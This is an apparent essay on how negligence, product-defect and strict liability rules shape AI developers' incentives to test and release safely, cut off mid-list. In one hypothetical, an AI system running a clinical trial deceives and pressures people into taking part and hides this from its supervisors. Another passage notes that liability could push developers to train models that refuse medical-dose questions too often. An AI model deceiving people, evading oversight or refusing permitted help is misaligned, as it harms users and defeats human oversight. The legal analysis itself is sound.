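# Fault-Based and Defect-Based Liability and AI Developers' Incentives to Invest in Safety

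## What negligence, product defect and strict liability ask a court to decide

Courts use liability law to decide who pays when one party's activity injures another. They have two main approaches to injuries from products. Under negligence, or fault-based liability, the injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under defect-based liability, the producer pays if a defect in the product caused the harm, even if no one proves carelessness. Under a harsher rule, strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, and the injured party doesn't have to prove fault or, in the rule's pure form, a defect. The choice of rule matters for AI developers because the prospect of paying damages can either push a company to look for dangers in its systems or discourage it from looking.

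*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces how American courts changed their approach to liability as products changed. In the nineteenth century, an injured person could usually sue only the seller she had a contract with. Early in the twentieth, the court in *MacPherson v. Buick* let people hurt by cars sue the manufacturer for negligence. By mid-century, as factories mass-produced goods, judges were holding makers liable for defective products even when the makers had taken all reasonable care. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the California Supreme Court borrowed law professor Page Keeton's summary of the change, "from fault to defect", meaning that the victim has to allege a defect in the product but no longer has to allege that the maker was at fault.

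Suppose a company sells an AI health assistant. A user who is on a blood thinner asks it what to take for back pain. The assistant recommends ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely in people on blood thinners. A few days later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach, and she sues the company.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

To win in negligence, she has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that she suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm (Herbosch 2025, *Liability for AI Agents*). Duty is the easiest of these to prove, because software developers generally owe their users reliable software and adequate instructions for using it. Most of the dispute is over breach, because she has to point to something the company did or failed to do, such as never testing the assistant on common drug combinations or ignoring earlier complaints.

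The best-known test of carelessness comes from a sunken barge. On 4 January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank. Her attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours before she broke away. Had he been aboard, he could have called for help from two tugs with pumps. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is careless if

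B < P × L

Hand offered the formula tentatively and tied it to the circumstances. The danger is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and an attendant sometimes has to go ashore. The court held only that the barge owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and it left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that ten users of the health assistant a year would suffer a serious bleed after advice of this kind, at a cost of $100,000 each. An automatic check of every answer against a list of dangerous drug combinations would cost $300,000 a year and prevent eight of the ten bleeds. The check would avoid $800,000 of expected harm, so B is less than PL and leaving it out is careless. Having pharmacists read every answer would prevent the last two bleeds, but it would cost $5 million a year to avoid $200,000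 of expected harm, so a court following Hand would not blame the company for declining.

The comparison runs one precaution at a time. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, gives the general form. If s is spending on safety per unit sold, r(s) the risk of injury at that level of spending and L the loss, then reasonable care is the level s* at which

1 = −r′(s*) × L

In words, the company has been careful enough when one more dollar spent on safety would save only one dollar of expected injury.

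Real cases rarely provide exact numbers, and Herbosch explains why AI makes them harder to find. No single measure captures how accurate a medical system is, because missing a danger and raising a false alarm are different errors with different consequences. An assistant that sent everyone to a doctor would never recommend the wrong painkiller, but it would be nearly useless. More testing nearly always finds something, but at some point its cost exceeds its benefit. A developer is also not negligent just because its system fails to outperform human doctors or rival products. The company can therefore argue that it tested as much as a reasonable developer would, that the missing precaution cost too much, or that it had no reason to suspect the problem.

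If the court accepts any of those answers, the user pays for her own hospital stay. The two bleeds a year that only the pharmacists could have stopped are residual harm, meaning harm that still occurs after the company has taken reasonable precautions. Under negligence, the victims or their insurers pay for residual harm.

### Strict liability in its pure form

Under pure strict liability, the same user would need to prove only that the assistant's advice caused her injury. The company could still dispute causation, for instance by showing that she already had an ulcer or never read the answer. It could not defend itself by pointing to its testing records or the cost of pharmacists. It would pay for all ten bleeds if it left out the automatic check, and for the two that would still occur if it included the check.

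Product cases almost never work this way, although lawyers call the usual rule "strict products liability". Geistfeld points out that this rule differs from strict liability because the seller pays only if the product has a defect. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court repeated an earlier ruling that strict liability "has never been, and is not now, absolute liability", so a maker is not its customers' insurer. Liability therefore depends largely on what counts as a defect.

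### Three kinds of defect

Herbosch lists four things a user must show to bring a products claim: that the assistant is a product, that the company sold it, that it reached her unaltered, and that a defect in it caused her damage. Whether software is a product is still contested in American courts. A person who lost only money, without injury or property damage, generally has no products claim.

The main American catalogue of defects is in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose volume on products liability dates from 1998. A Restatement is a treatise that summarises the law for judges, who are free to depart from it. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open casebook, reprints the definitions:

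- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's intended design, however careful the maker was. The company designed the assistant to check for drug interactions, but one server ran a damaged copy of the list and let the ibuprofen answer through.
- A **design defect** exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. Here no copy of the assistant has an interaction check at all.
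- A **warning defect** exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe. The company never told people on blood thinners to ask a pharmacist first.

"Defect" is not one standard, mostly because the definitions of design and warning defects include the word "foreseeable" and the definition of a manufacturing defect does not. The company is liable for a bleed caused by the damaged server even if its quality control was the best available. If the missing check caused the bleed, the user has to argue about what a reasonable design would have contained, which is close to arguing about what a reasonable designer would have done.

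Geistfeld reports the legal scholar Gary Schwartz's practical argument for treating manufacturing errors more strictly. Schwartz argues that most of these errors come from carelessness, but that victims would find it very hard to show what went wrong on the production line. Requiring proof of fault would protect the few manufacturers who were not careless, but it would also defeat many valid claims.

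Whether a claim alleges a manufacturing defect or a design defect can decide a case. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007, reprinted by CALI), the rear axle of a nearly new pickup had come loose, and the parties disagreed about whether this caused the crash or resulted from it. The jury awarded the driver $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury instructions did not say that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from the maker's specifications. Without that requirement, the court reasoned, jurors might have held Ford liable for the pickup's design, which in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative. The court added that a product's failure does not in general prove a defect. A Texas user of the health assistant therefore could not prove a defect just by showing that it gave a bad answer.

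Every copy of an AI model normally behaves as its developer built it, so most AI faults look like design defects. Herbosch accepts that the distinction between design and manufacturing defects fits AI badly, and argues that courts should class inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. If the assistant recommended ibuprofen because its medical training data were full of errors, the company would then be liable however carefully it had collected the data. If the errors were classed as a design defect instead, the company could argue that cleaner data would have cost more than the harm they prevented.

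### Two tests for a bad design

*Barker* arose from a 1970 accident in which Ray Barker, a construction worker, was using a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load began to tip. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. His experts said the machine should have had outriggers (stabilising arms), a roll bar and seat belts. The maker's experts replied that the loader was not meant for such terrain, and that seat belts would have trapped an operator who needed to get out fast. The jury found for the defendants, 10 to 2. The California Supreme Court reversed because the trial judge had defined a design defect incorrectly, and it set out two tests, either of which is enough for the victim to win.

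Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user is entitled to expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. It can consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and the cost and drawbacks of that design. In the usual American version of this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have prevented harm worth more than the alternative's cost.

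This test applies Hand's comparison to the design instead of the conduct. The health assistant without an automatic check fails, because spending $300,000 on the check would have saved $800,000. The assistant with a check but no pharmacists passes. Geistfeld concludes that design cases under this test are in effect negligence cases, because a maker whose design reduces risk efficiently owes nothing for the injuries that remain. Courts also tend to keep the inquiry narrow. They will compare a subcompact car with the same car with a better-placed fuel tank, but rarely ask whether anyone should sell subcompacts. By analogy, the user's lawyers would do better to argue that the assistant needed a check than that machines should not give medical advice.

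The consumer-expectations test is harder to pin down because its strictness depends on what users believe, as Geistfeld shows. If people underestimate a danger, the product will always be more dangerous than they expected, so the maker can lose even with the safest design worth its cost. If people know the danger well, the product always meets their expectations and the maker is never liable. An AI assistant that its users trust like a doctor would then be easy to call defective, while one that everybody knows to be unreliable would be nearly immune, which seems backwards. The California court kept the risk-utility test as an alternative so that a low public opinion of a dangerous product would not excuse its maker. Drawing on the torts scholar John Wade, it also noted that ordinary people often have no idea how safe a product could be. Judges can avoid both problems by asking what a *reasonable*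 consumer would expect, but a reasonable consumer expects the precautions that are worth their cost, which is the same standard as the Hand formula.

American states have mostly moved towards the risk-utility test. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) counts about half of them as having eliminated or restricted the older consumer expectations test. The Connecticut Supreme Court (2016) described courts as having turned to risk-utility "overwhelmingly", though Connecticut blends the two tests. The Restatement (Third) requires the victim to produce a reasonable alternative design, but Sharkey calls this requirement especially demanding and notes that courts have not widely adopted it. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court has declined to adopt the Restatement (Third) at all. In Minnesota, by contrast, *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement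 (Third)* concludes that nobody can still seriously deny that negligence principles control design and warning claims. The European Union's product liability directive starts from the safety that people are entitled to expect.

### What changes in a move from fault to defect

Replacing a fault test with a defect test can change what a court judges, what it assumes the company knew, and who bears the burden of proof and the residual harm.

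In a defect case, the jury judges the product, here the assistant, rather than the company's conduct. In a negligence case, the health company would defend its conduct by showing the jury its testing programme, the pharmacists it consulted and the industry practice it followed. The California court said explicitly that a maker who took every reasonable precaution can still lose a defect case if the jury concludes, in hindsight, that the design is unsafe. This difference matters less than it may seem when the jury applies a risk-utility test, because careful designers usually produce reasonable designs, but it matters a good deal when a careful process has missed a bad fault.

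The outcome in such cases depends on what the court assumes the developer knew. Suppose the assistant does have an interaction check, but it fails when a user misspells her blood thinner in one particular way, and nobody at the company knew. In negligence, the user must show that a reasonable developer would have found the fault. Some courts instead impute knowledge, treating the producer as having known of the risk whether or not it did. Wade proposed that courts assume the defendant knew of the danger, then ask whether it was negligent to sell the product anyway. Under that test the assistant is defective, because no sensible company would knowingly release it with a gap it could close in an afternoon. Imputed knowledge makes the most difference for faults like this one, which are hard to find but cheap to fix.

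The New Jersey Supreme Court took the assumption that a maker knew of its product's dangers furthest in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). Workers exposed to asbestos from the 1930s onwards sued its makers for failing to warn them. The makers answered that until the 1960s nobody could have known of the danger at the levels these workers breathed. The court accepted this for the sake of argument but still struck out the defence. It called imputed knowledge a legal fiction, meaning that what the maker knew is irrelevant. It also doubted that juries could work out what science might have discovered in a given year, and observed that the state of knowledge depends partly on how much the industry spends on safety research.

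Two years later the same court pulled back in *Feldman v. Lederle*, a case about an antibiotic that had turned a child's teeth grey. It held that drug makers must warn of dangers they know of or should know of from reasonably obtainable information. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Feldman v. Lederle Labs* records that the court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances, but required the maker to prove that the information was not reasonably obtainable. California's *Anderson*, another asbestos case, also limits warning claims to risks that were known or knowable when the product was sold, a limit the court described as the majority position among the states. The court worried that companies would stop developing new products if later science could make them liable for dangers that nobody could have foreseen.

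European law has a similar limit, the development-risk defence, which lets a producer escape liability by proving that the state of science did not allow the defect to be discovered. This defence is much narrower than reasonable care. A company that tested for a month, as a sensible developer would, has a defence to a negligence claim, but it cannot use the development-risk defence if a year of testing with existing methods would have exposed the misspelling fault.

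The burden of proof can also shift to the company. In negligence, the user has to prove from outside the company that it was careless. Under the risk-utility part of *Barker*, she has to prove that the design caused her injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that the feasibility and cost of other designs are technical matters that the maker knows best, which is at least as true of a large AI model as of the loader in that case. The Restatement (Third) leaves the burden on the user, who would have to identify a better design, probably with a hired expert and without access to the model.

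Residual harm is the harm least often shifted from the user to the company. The company bears it when it results from a manufacturing defect, or when a court applies a consumer-expectations test and the product was less safe than users expected. Under a risk-utility test, the user still bears it, as in negligence.

Moving from fault to defect liability therefore changes more under some versions of the defect rule than under others. The table shows who would bear the loss from the user's bleed. The first two columns cover a hidden flaw that the company could have fixed cheaply had it known. The last column covers a known flaw that the company adequately warned about.

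| Rule | Only a longer search than reasonable care requires would have found the fault | No search could have found it | The company knew, but no fix was worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | User | User | User |
| Design defect under the Restatement (Third) | User, unless the court calls the risk foreseeable | User | User |
| Defect rule with a development-risk defence | Company | User, if the company proves it | Depends on the test for defect |
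| Imputed knowledge, no defence for unknowable risks | Company | Company | User |
| Manufacturing defect | Company | Company | Company |
| Pure strict liability | Company | Company | Company |

A state that replaced negligence with the Restatement's design rule would hardly change the company's liability. A defect rule with a development-risk defence, however, would make the company pay for faults it could have found only by searching harder than negligence law requires.

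## How each rule changes spending on precautions and the decision to release

Economists usually compare liability rules by working out what a company would do if it cared only about its own costs. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. Let x be the company's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident causes. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The total cost to society is

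x + p(x)h

and the efficient level of care, x*, is the level that makes this sum smallest.

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that manages computer networks for paying customers. A bad error could spread to a hospital that has never dealt with the developer and cause $100 million of harm. For $3 million, the developer can limit the commands the agent may run. For $6 million, it can also hire people to approve the risky ones. These figures are invented. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and the last column assumes the court requires $3 million of care.

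| Care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4% | 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 2% | 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Society does best when the developer spends 3, because spending another 3 would reduce expected harm by only 2. Under strict liability the developer pays for every accident, so its costs match society's and it spends 3. Under negligence it also spends 3. If it spent nothing, it would be liable, at an expected cost of 10. Spending 6 would gain it nothing, because spending 3 is already enough to avoid liability. Shavell credits this result to a 1973 paper by Brown.

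If the court sets the standard correctly, the developer takes no more care under strict liability than under negligence. Switching to strict liability only shifts the residual harm, worth 4, from the hospital to the developer. A design-defect rule with a risk-utility test would again work like negligence.

Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm, but under negligence it must also determine the efficient level of care and what the company did. Shavell notes that courts can barely observe some kinds of care, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Courts can't include this care in the negligence standard, so strict liability gives drivers a reason to take it and negligence does not. AI development probably involves a lot of care of this kind. For example, an engineer who double-checks a strange output before release may leave no evidence for a court to examine.

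### Whether to release at all

A company also decides how much of a risky activity to do, which economists call its activity level. In Shavell's model, z is the number of times the company engages in the activity and b(z) its benefit from doing so. Society wants it to continue until the benefit of one more unit equals the full cost of that unit:

b′(z) = x* + p(x*)h

Under strict liability, the company bears both the cost of care and the expected harm that remains despite that care. Under negligence, a company that takes due care pays only for the care, which costs x* per unit of activity, so it expands its activity z until the marginal benefit b′(z) equals x*. This is more activity than is socially optimal, and the excess grows with the remaining expected harm.

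An AI developer's main activity decision is whether to release a model. Suppose releasing the network agent is worth 5 to the developer before it pays for care or accidents. Under negligence it pays only for care, so it earns 5 − 3 = 2 and releases the agent. Under strict liability it also pays for accidents and would lose 2 (5 − 7 = −2), so it holds the agent back. If nobody else gains from the release, society would lose 2 as well, so only strict liability leads to the right decision.

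The legal scholar Gabriel Weil rests much of the case for strict liability on this gap. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but generally not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system given how little anyone knows about controlling it. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* says that current law doesn't count refraining from building or deploying a system as a reasonable precaution.

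Weil argues in a July 2026 manuscript (discussed in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that some failures come from AI behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In those cases, a court cannot identify a precaution that the developer failed to take, so the victim loses the case.

Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong about the law. Although one can describe releasing a model despite a large remaining risk as too much activity, Ramakrishnan finds it more natural to call it carelessness in releasing models. Courts have also held that some things are too dangerous to do at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a cricket ball hit out of the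 ground, Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play it there.

Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss such claims, partly out of deference to social norms. People accept the ordinary risks of driving, including those of a needlessly long route. Ramakrishnan doubts that they accept the release of a dangerous AI system even if nobody could have made it safer, and thinks a developer who argued this in its defence would invite punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling a model's dangerous behaviour unpredictable or unpreventable. Developers have instead said that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when Adam Raine's family sued over the teenager's suicide.

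That last point is weaker evidence than *Lance*, because a developer that pleads thorough testing invites the court to judge its precautions, which is the narrow inquiry Weil predicts. *Lance* shows that a negligence court can consider whether a product should have been sold at all. But it concerned a drug that allegedly should not have been on the market for anyone, and few AI models will be as easy to condemn. Juries would more often face a model that helps many people and occasionally causes serious harm. Courts rarely ask whether anyone should sell subcompact cars, and they may be just as slow to ask whether anyone should release such a model.

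### Benefits the developer does not collect

Ramakrishnan's other objection is that strict liability makes the developer of a general-purpose model bear all of the costs while it collects only some of the benefits, because many people who benefit from the model never pay the developer. This objection would hold even if Weil were right about the courts.

Suppose the network agent also finds security holes in widely used software, which is worth 4 to people other than the developer and its customers. The release is now worth 5 + 4 − 7 = 2 to society. Under strict liability the developer still expects to lose 2, so it does not release the agent.

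| | No outside benefits | Outside benefits of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Society's gain from release | −2 | 2 |
| Negligence, if the court judges only precautions | Developer releases | Developer releases |
| Negligence, if the court also judges the release | Developer holds back | Developer releases |
| Strict liability | Developer holds back | Developer holds back |
| Strict liability plus a subsidy equal to the outside benefits | Developer holds back | Developer releases |

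Two of these rules lead developers to spend the right amount on precautions and make the right decision about release, and both require someone to estimate the outside benefits. A judge or jury does this after an accident under the broader kind of negligence, while the government does it beforehand with a subsidy.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) favors supporting research through direct subsidies rather than reduced liability. Governments already use grants, tax credits and prizes for this purpose, and Weil regards excusing developers from liability for part of the harm they cause as a poorly targeted subsidy. Weil also argues that negligence liability only pushes companies to adopt established safety practices, while strict liability gives them a reason to look for new ones.

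Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy for AI development in general wouldn't correct the many small decisions that determine what a model will do. Suppose a developer must pay whenever users harm themselves by misusing its model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine. It will train the model to refuse such questions too often, however much public money it receives. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would help, and no legislature is likely to write one. The same liability could also push developers away from consumer chatbots and towards business customers, who bring fewer lawsuits.

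I doubt any practical subsidy would meet this objection. But the objection is much weaker against strict liability that applies only to disasters. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would make developers of the most powerful general-purpose models strictly liable only when a model causes at least 100 deaths, serious injuries to at least 500 people, significant disruption to critical infrastructure or at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill would not cover most bad medical answers.

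Ramakrishnan has doubts about narrow rules too. A model that can find weaknesses in code may help defenders more than attackers, but strict liability would not count that benefit when an attacker did great damage. A narrow rule also applies to the accidents that a company is least likely to be able to pay for.

### When courts or users misjudge the risk

The model assumes that the court sets the right standard of care. If the court wrongly demands 6, the developer will spend 6, because spending only 3 would make it liable for accidents and bring its expected cost to 7. Society then spends an extra 3 to prevent 2 of harm. If the court wrongly decides that no precaution is necessary, the developer spends nothing and expected harm rises to 10. Weil points out that strict liability avoids this kind of mistake because the court doesn't have to set a standard.

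A developer may also be unable to predict what a court will decide. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, describe a 1986 model by Craswell and Calfee in which uncertainty about the standard makes negligence resemble strict liability. If a developer that spends 3 still expects to lose half of its cases, it pays for half of the remaining harm. Its cost rises from 3 to 5, which eliminates the profit from releasing the agent, so negligence can also discourage useful releases. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges dismiss weak claims early by ruling that the company owed no duty or plainly didn't breach one.

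Courts' errors may affect new products most. Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* observes that a new product can be safer than the one it replaces and still carry an unfamiliar risk. If courts are harsher on unfamiliar risks, liability will discourage some products that would have reduced injuries overall. Courts could easily treat an AI system this way if it prevents many ordinary medical errors but makes a few strange ones of its own.

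Users' beliefs about risk matter when users are the ones who get hurt. Suppose the agent can harm only its paying customers, and they know the risk. Under negligence they'll pay 4 less for it, because they bear the residual harm. The developer's earnings before the cost of care fall from 5 to 1, so after spending 3 on care it would lose 2, as under strict liability. In this idealised market the developer would take efficient care even with no liability, because careless design would cost it even more in lost sales. Daughety and Reinganum conclude that having no liability would then be best, because lawsuits are expensive and add nothing.

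Real customers often can't tell how risky an AI system is. If they believe the chance of an accident is 1% when it is 4%, they take only 1 off the price, and the developer earns 5 − 1 − 3 = 1 by releasing a system that costs society more than it is worth. If they can't observe care at all, a developer facing no liability has little reason to spend on it. Daughety and Reinganum report Spence's 1977 result that strict liability leads to efficient care in a competitive market even when customers misjudge safety. Polinsky and Rogerson found an exception for monopolies in 1983. A monopolist sells too little, and customers who think its product is safer than it is buy more under negligence, so their mistake partly corrects the shortage.

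Outsiders such as the hospital have no such influence because they aren't buying anything, so liability matters most for them. Under negligence, however, a developer that has met the standard can ignore their losses more easily than anyone else's.

### Developers that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. If it is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages, it leaves the harm it can't pay for out of its calculations. Suppose the developer in the hospital accident has only $40 million. Under strict liability, its expected cost if it spends nothing on precautions is now 10% of $40 million, or $4 million. If it spends $3 million, its expected cost is $3 million plus 4% of $40 million, or $4.6 million, so it spends nothing.

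Under negligence, the same developer would still take care, because precautions costing $3 million would free it from an expected liability of $4 million. In this example, strict liability no longer gives the developer enough incentive to take care once its assets fall below $50 million, while negligence does so until they fall below $30 million. Economists have long known that negligence often gives companies near insolvency a stronger incentive to take care, because a careful company avoids paying any damages.

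Ramakrishnan applies this to disasters that could bankrupt even the richest developers. A developer worth less than $1 trillion might have two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage but earns a higher profit. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release may persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can use this argument to press for more testing and better safeguards under negligence, but not under strict liability.

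This advantage has limits, which another of Ramakrishnan's examples can illustrate. A developer with $5 billion faces a possible disaster costing $200 billion. It can spend $10 million to reduce the risk to 1%, $50 million for 0.5%, or $200 million for 0.1%. Society would gain most from the $200 million programme. But because the developer can lose at most $5 billion, the $10 million programme costs it only $60 million in total, including expected liability. Even if the $200 million programme were certain to free it from liability, and nothing less would, the developer would still choose the $10 million programme. If a court required only the $50 million programme, the developer would choose that one, because $50 million is less than $60 million. Negligence therefore improves care near insolvency, but meeting a standard set at the efficient level can cost a developer more than risking liability.

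The problem already exists on a smaller scale. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) calls AI legal services a classic case because many providers are young companies whose possible liabilities far exceed their funds.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy. The insurer can pay after an accident, and if it adjusts its premiums to the risk, the developer pays for that risk in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that companies take less care when bankruptcy limits their losses. One of them, Boomhower's (2019) study of drilling, found that requiring insurance improved outcomes. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the remedy, though the argument for it is standard. The remedy depends on insurers being able to tell careful developers from careless ones.

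Weil would also require insurance, with coverage that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. But no insurer could cover the largest disasters, so Weil proposes charging developers for that risk through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, at a cost of $100,000 each. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, so the developer would pay for the risk of catastrophe even though none happened.

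The arithmetic works only if such cases reliably reach court. If a deployment this dangerous led to a successful lawsuit one time in ten, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk, unless the jury multiplied the award by ten. Weil acknowledges that the remedy fails when small warning accidents are rare. Legislation would probably be necessary too, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, courts dislike awards that are a large multiple of compensation (here 200 times), and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur.

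Developers might also learn to prevent the warning accidents without preventing the catastrophe. When a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* raised a related worry, Weil accepted that liability could give companies strong reasons to eliminate warning signs. Weil would therefore tie the damages to how far the precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large one. That is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to estimate something that AI researchers would struggle to measure.

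### What researchers have measured

The theory doesn't predict how large these effects are. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their spending on research and development. Higher liability costs went with more research and more new products at low and moderate cost levels, but with less of both at very high levels. At the sample's average liability cost, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on production processes, which fits the idea that companies were responding to claims about defective designs.

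This is encouraging for liability in general, but some of the research spending may have gone into features with no effect on injuries. Industries with higher liability costs also differ from others in many ways that a statistical comparison may miss.

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) examines what happened to medical-device patents when American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. Patenting fell, mostly among inventors in the states that had passed the limits, and fell most in fields where malpractice claims were common. The limits did not seem to affect the most valuable or least valuable patents. A plausible explanation for the decline is that doctors who worry about lawsuits will pay for devices that make treatment safer, so reducing their liability shrinks the market for those devices. This suggests that making hospitals or employers liable for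 using an AI system could increase demand for safer systems, even if the developer never pays damages. The study doesn't show what happens when the makers' own liability changes, which later studies of device litigation examine more directly.

Evidence from small aircraft is less favourable to liability. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most product claims against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compared planes before and after they reached that age. Accidents became less likely once the maker was no longer liable, and the behaviour of owners and pilots suggested that they took more care.

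Shavell's model allows for this. When victims can reduce a risk themselves, full compensation gives them less reason to do so, and a rule that denies payment to careless victims can restore the incentive. The aircraft study is weak evidence about how carefully manufacturers design new planes, because the planes losing cover had left the factory 18 years earlier. Victims' incentive to take care matters for AI tools whose users can check the output or limit what the tool is allowed to do, but it matters very little for the hospital in the earlier example, which had no way to protect itself from an agent it had never heard of.

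None of the three studies compares a fault rule with a defect rule for otherwise similar products. They show that liability changes behaviour, sometimes in the wrong direction, and the cross-industry study suggests that the effect depends a good deal on how much firms expect to pay.

### The dispute over whether product liability is worth its cost

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) makes the broadest challenge, arguing that product liability is probably not worth its cost for many widely sold products. Companies already lose sales when their products hurt people, and regulators already require many safety features, so only the extra safety that liability adds should count in its favour. Polinsky and Shavell found no measurable gain in safety from liability for any of the several widely sold products that researchers had studied. Victims often have insurance,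 so liability partly duplicates compensation they would get anyway. The two sides together also spend more than a dollar on legal costs, on average, for each dollar that reaches a victim.

They do not call for immediate legal change. They think liability is more likely to be worthwhile for products that sell in small numbers, because customers and regulators pay less attention to them. They also find a stronger case for making companies pay strangers they harm, such as homeowners near a chemical plant that explodes, because strangers can't punish a company by refusing to buy from it.

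Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, call the evidence "surprisingly scant". They say it consists mainly of anecdotes about falling sales, a short review of inconclusive safety studies, and the well-known expense of lawsuits. They doubt that any area of law could survive a demand for this kind of proof. They also think the economists trust markets and regulators far too much and ignore the principle that someone wrongfully injured by a product should be able to hold its maker accountable.

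Their sharpest point is that Polinsky and Shavell's argument does not depend on the difference between fault and defect. If markets and regulation make liability unnecessary, they make negligence claims unnecessary too, and injured customers could end up with fewer rights than English law gave them in 1842. The argument is therefore about whether customers should be able to sue at all, and it gives no reason to prefer negligence to a defect rule.

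Goldberg and Zipursky seem right that failing to measure a safety gain is weak support for abolishing liability, since a real gain could be hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that makes products safer. The legal costs are harder to dismiss. They also matter to the choice between fault and defect, because a rule that makes claims easier to prove may make each claim cheaper but encourage more people to sue.

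Polinsky and Shavell's conditions only partly fit advanced AI. Chatbots are widely sold, and developers can lose customers after a well-publicised failure. But Ramakrishnan describes regulation of how companies develop and release these models as "anemic", and some of the worst accidents would injure people who never chose to use the system. Daughety and Reinganum add that customers and strangers can be hard to separate, as when a smoker's family breathes the smoke. A company that buys an AI agent is clearly a customer and a hospital whose network the agent damages is clearly a stranger, but a patient whose doctor relies on a chatbot is somewhere in between.

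## Whether a developer gains by testing for hidden faults

In the standard model of care, a developer knows the chance of an accident. With a new AI system, the developer often doesn't know this and has to pay for tests to find out. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) point out in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* that this information has value only if it arrives before the developer decides what to do.

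Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden fault that would cause $50 million of harm. A $2 million test would show whether the fault is there, and a $12 million repair would remove it. (These figures are invented, and the amounts below are in millions of dollars.) The cost to society is:

- 10 if the developer releases the model without testing it (20% × 50)
- 12 if it makes the repair without testing, in case the fault is there
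- 4.4 if it tests the model and repairs it only if necessary (2 + 20% × 12)

Society therefore gains 5.6 from the test. The developer's own gain depends on what it would have paid if it hadn't looked.

### What courts expect an ignorant developer to know

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, compared strict liability with several versions of negligence for uninsured companies that care only about their average costs. Under strict liability, the developer's costs again match society's, so it tests for hidden faults.

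Under negligence, the answer depends on how the court treats a developer that didn't know about the fault. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe four versions:

- **Complete negligence:** failing to test is careless in itself, so a developer that didn't test pays for any harm.
- **Conditional negligence:** the court asks whether the test was worth its cost. If it was, the developer should have made the repair that the test would have prompted. If it wasn't, the court expects only the care that suits someone who doesn't know.
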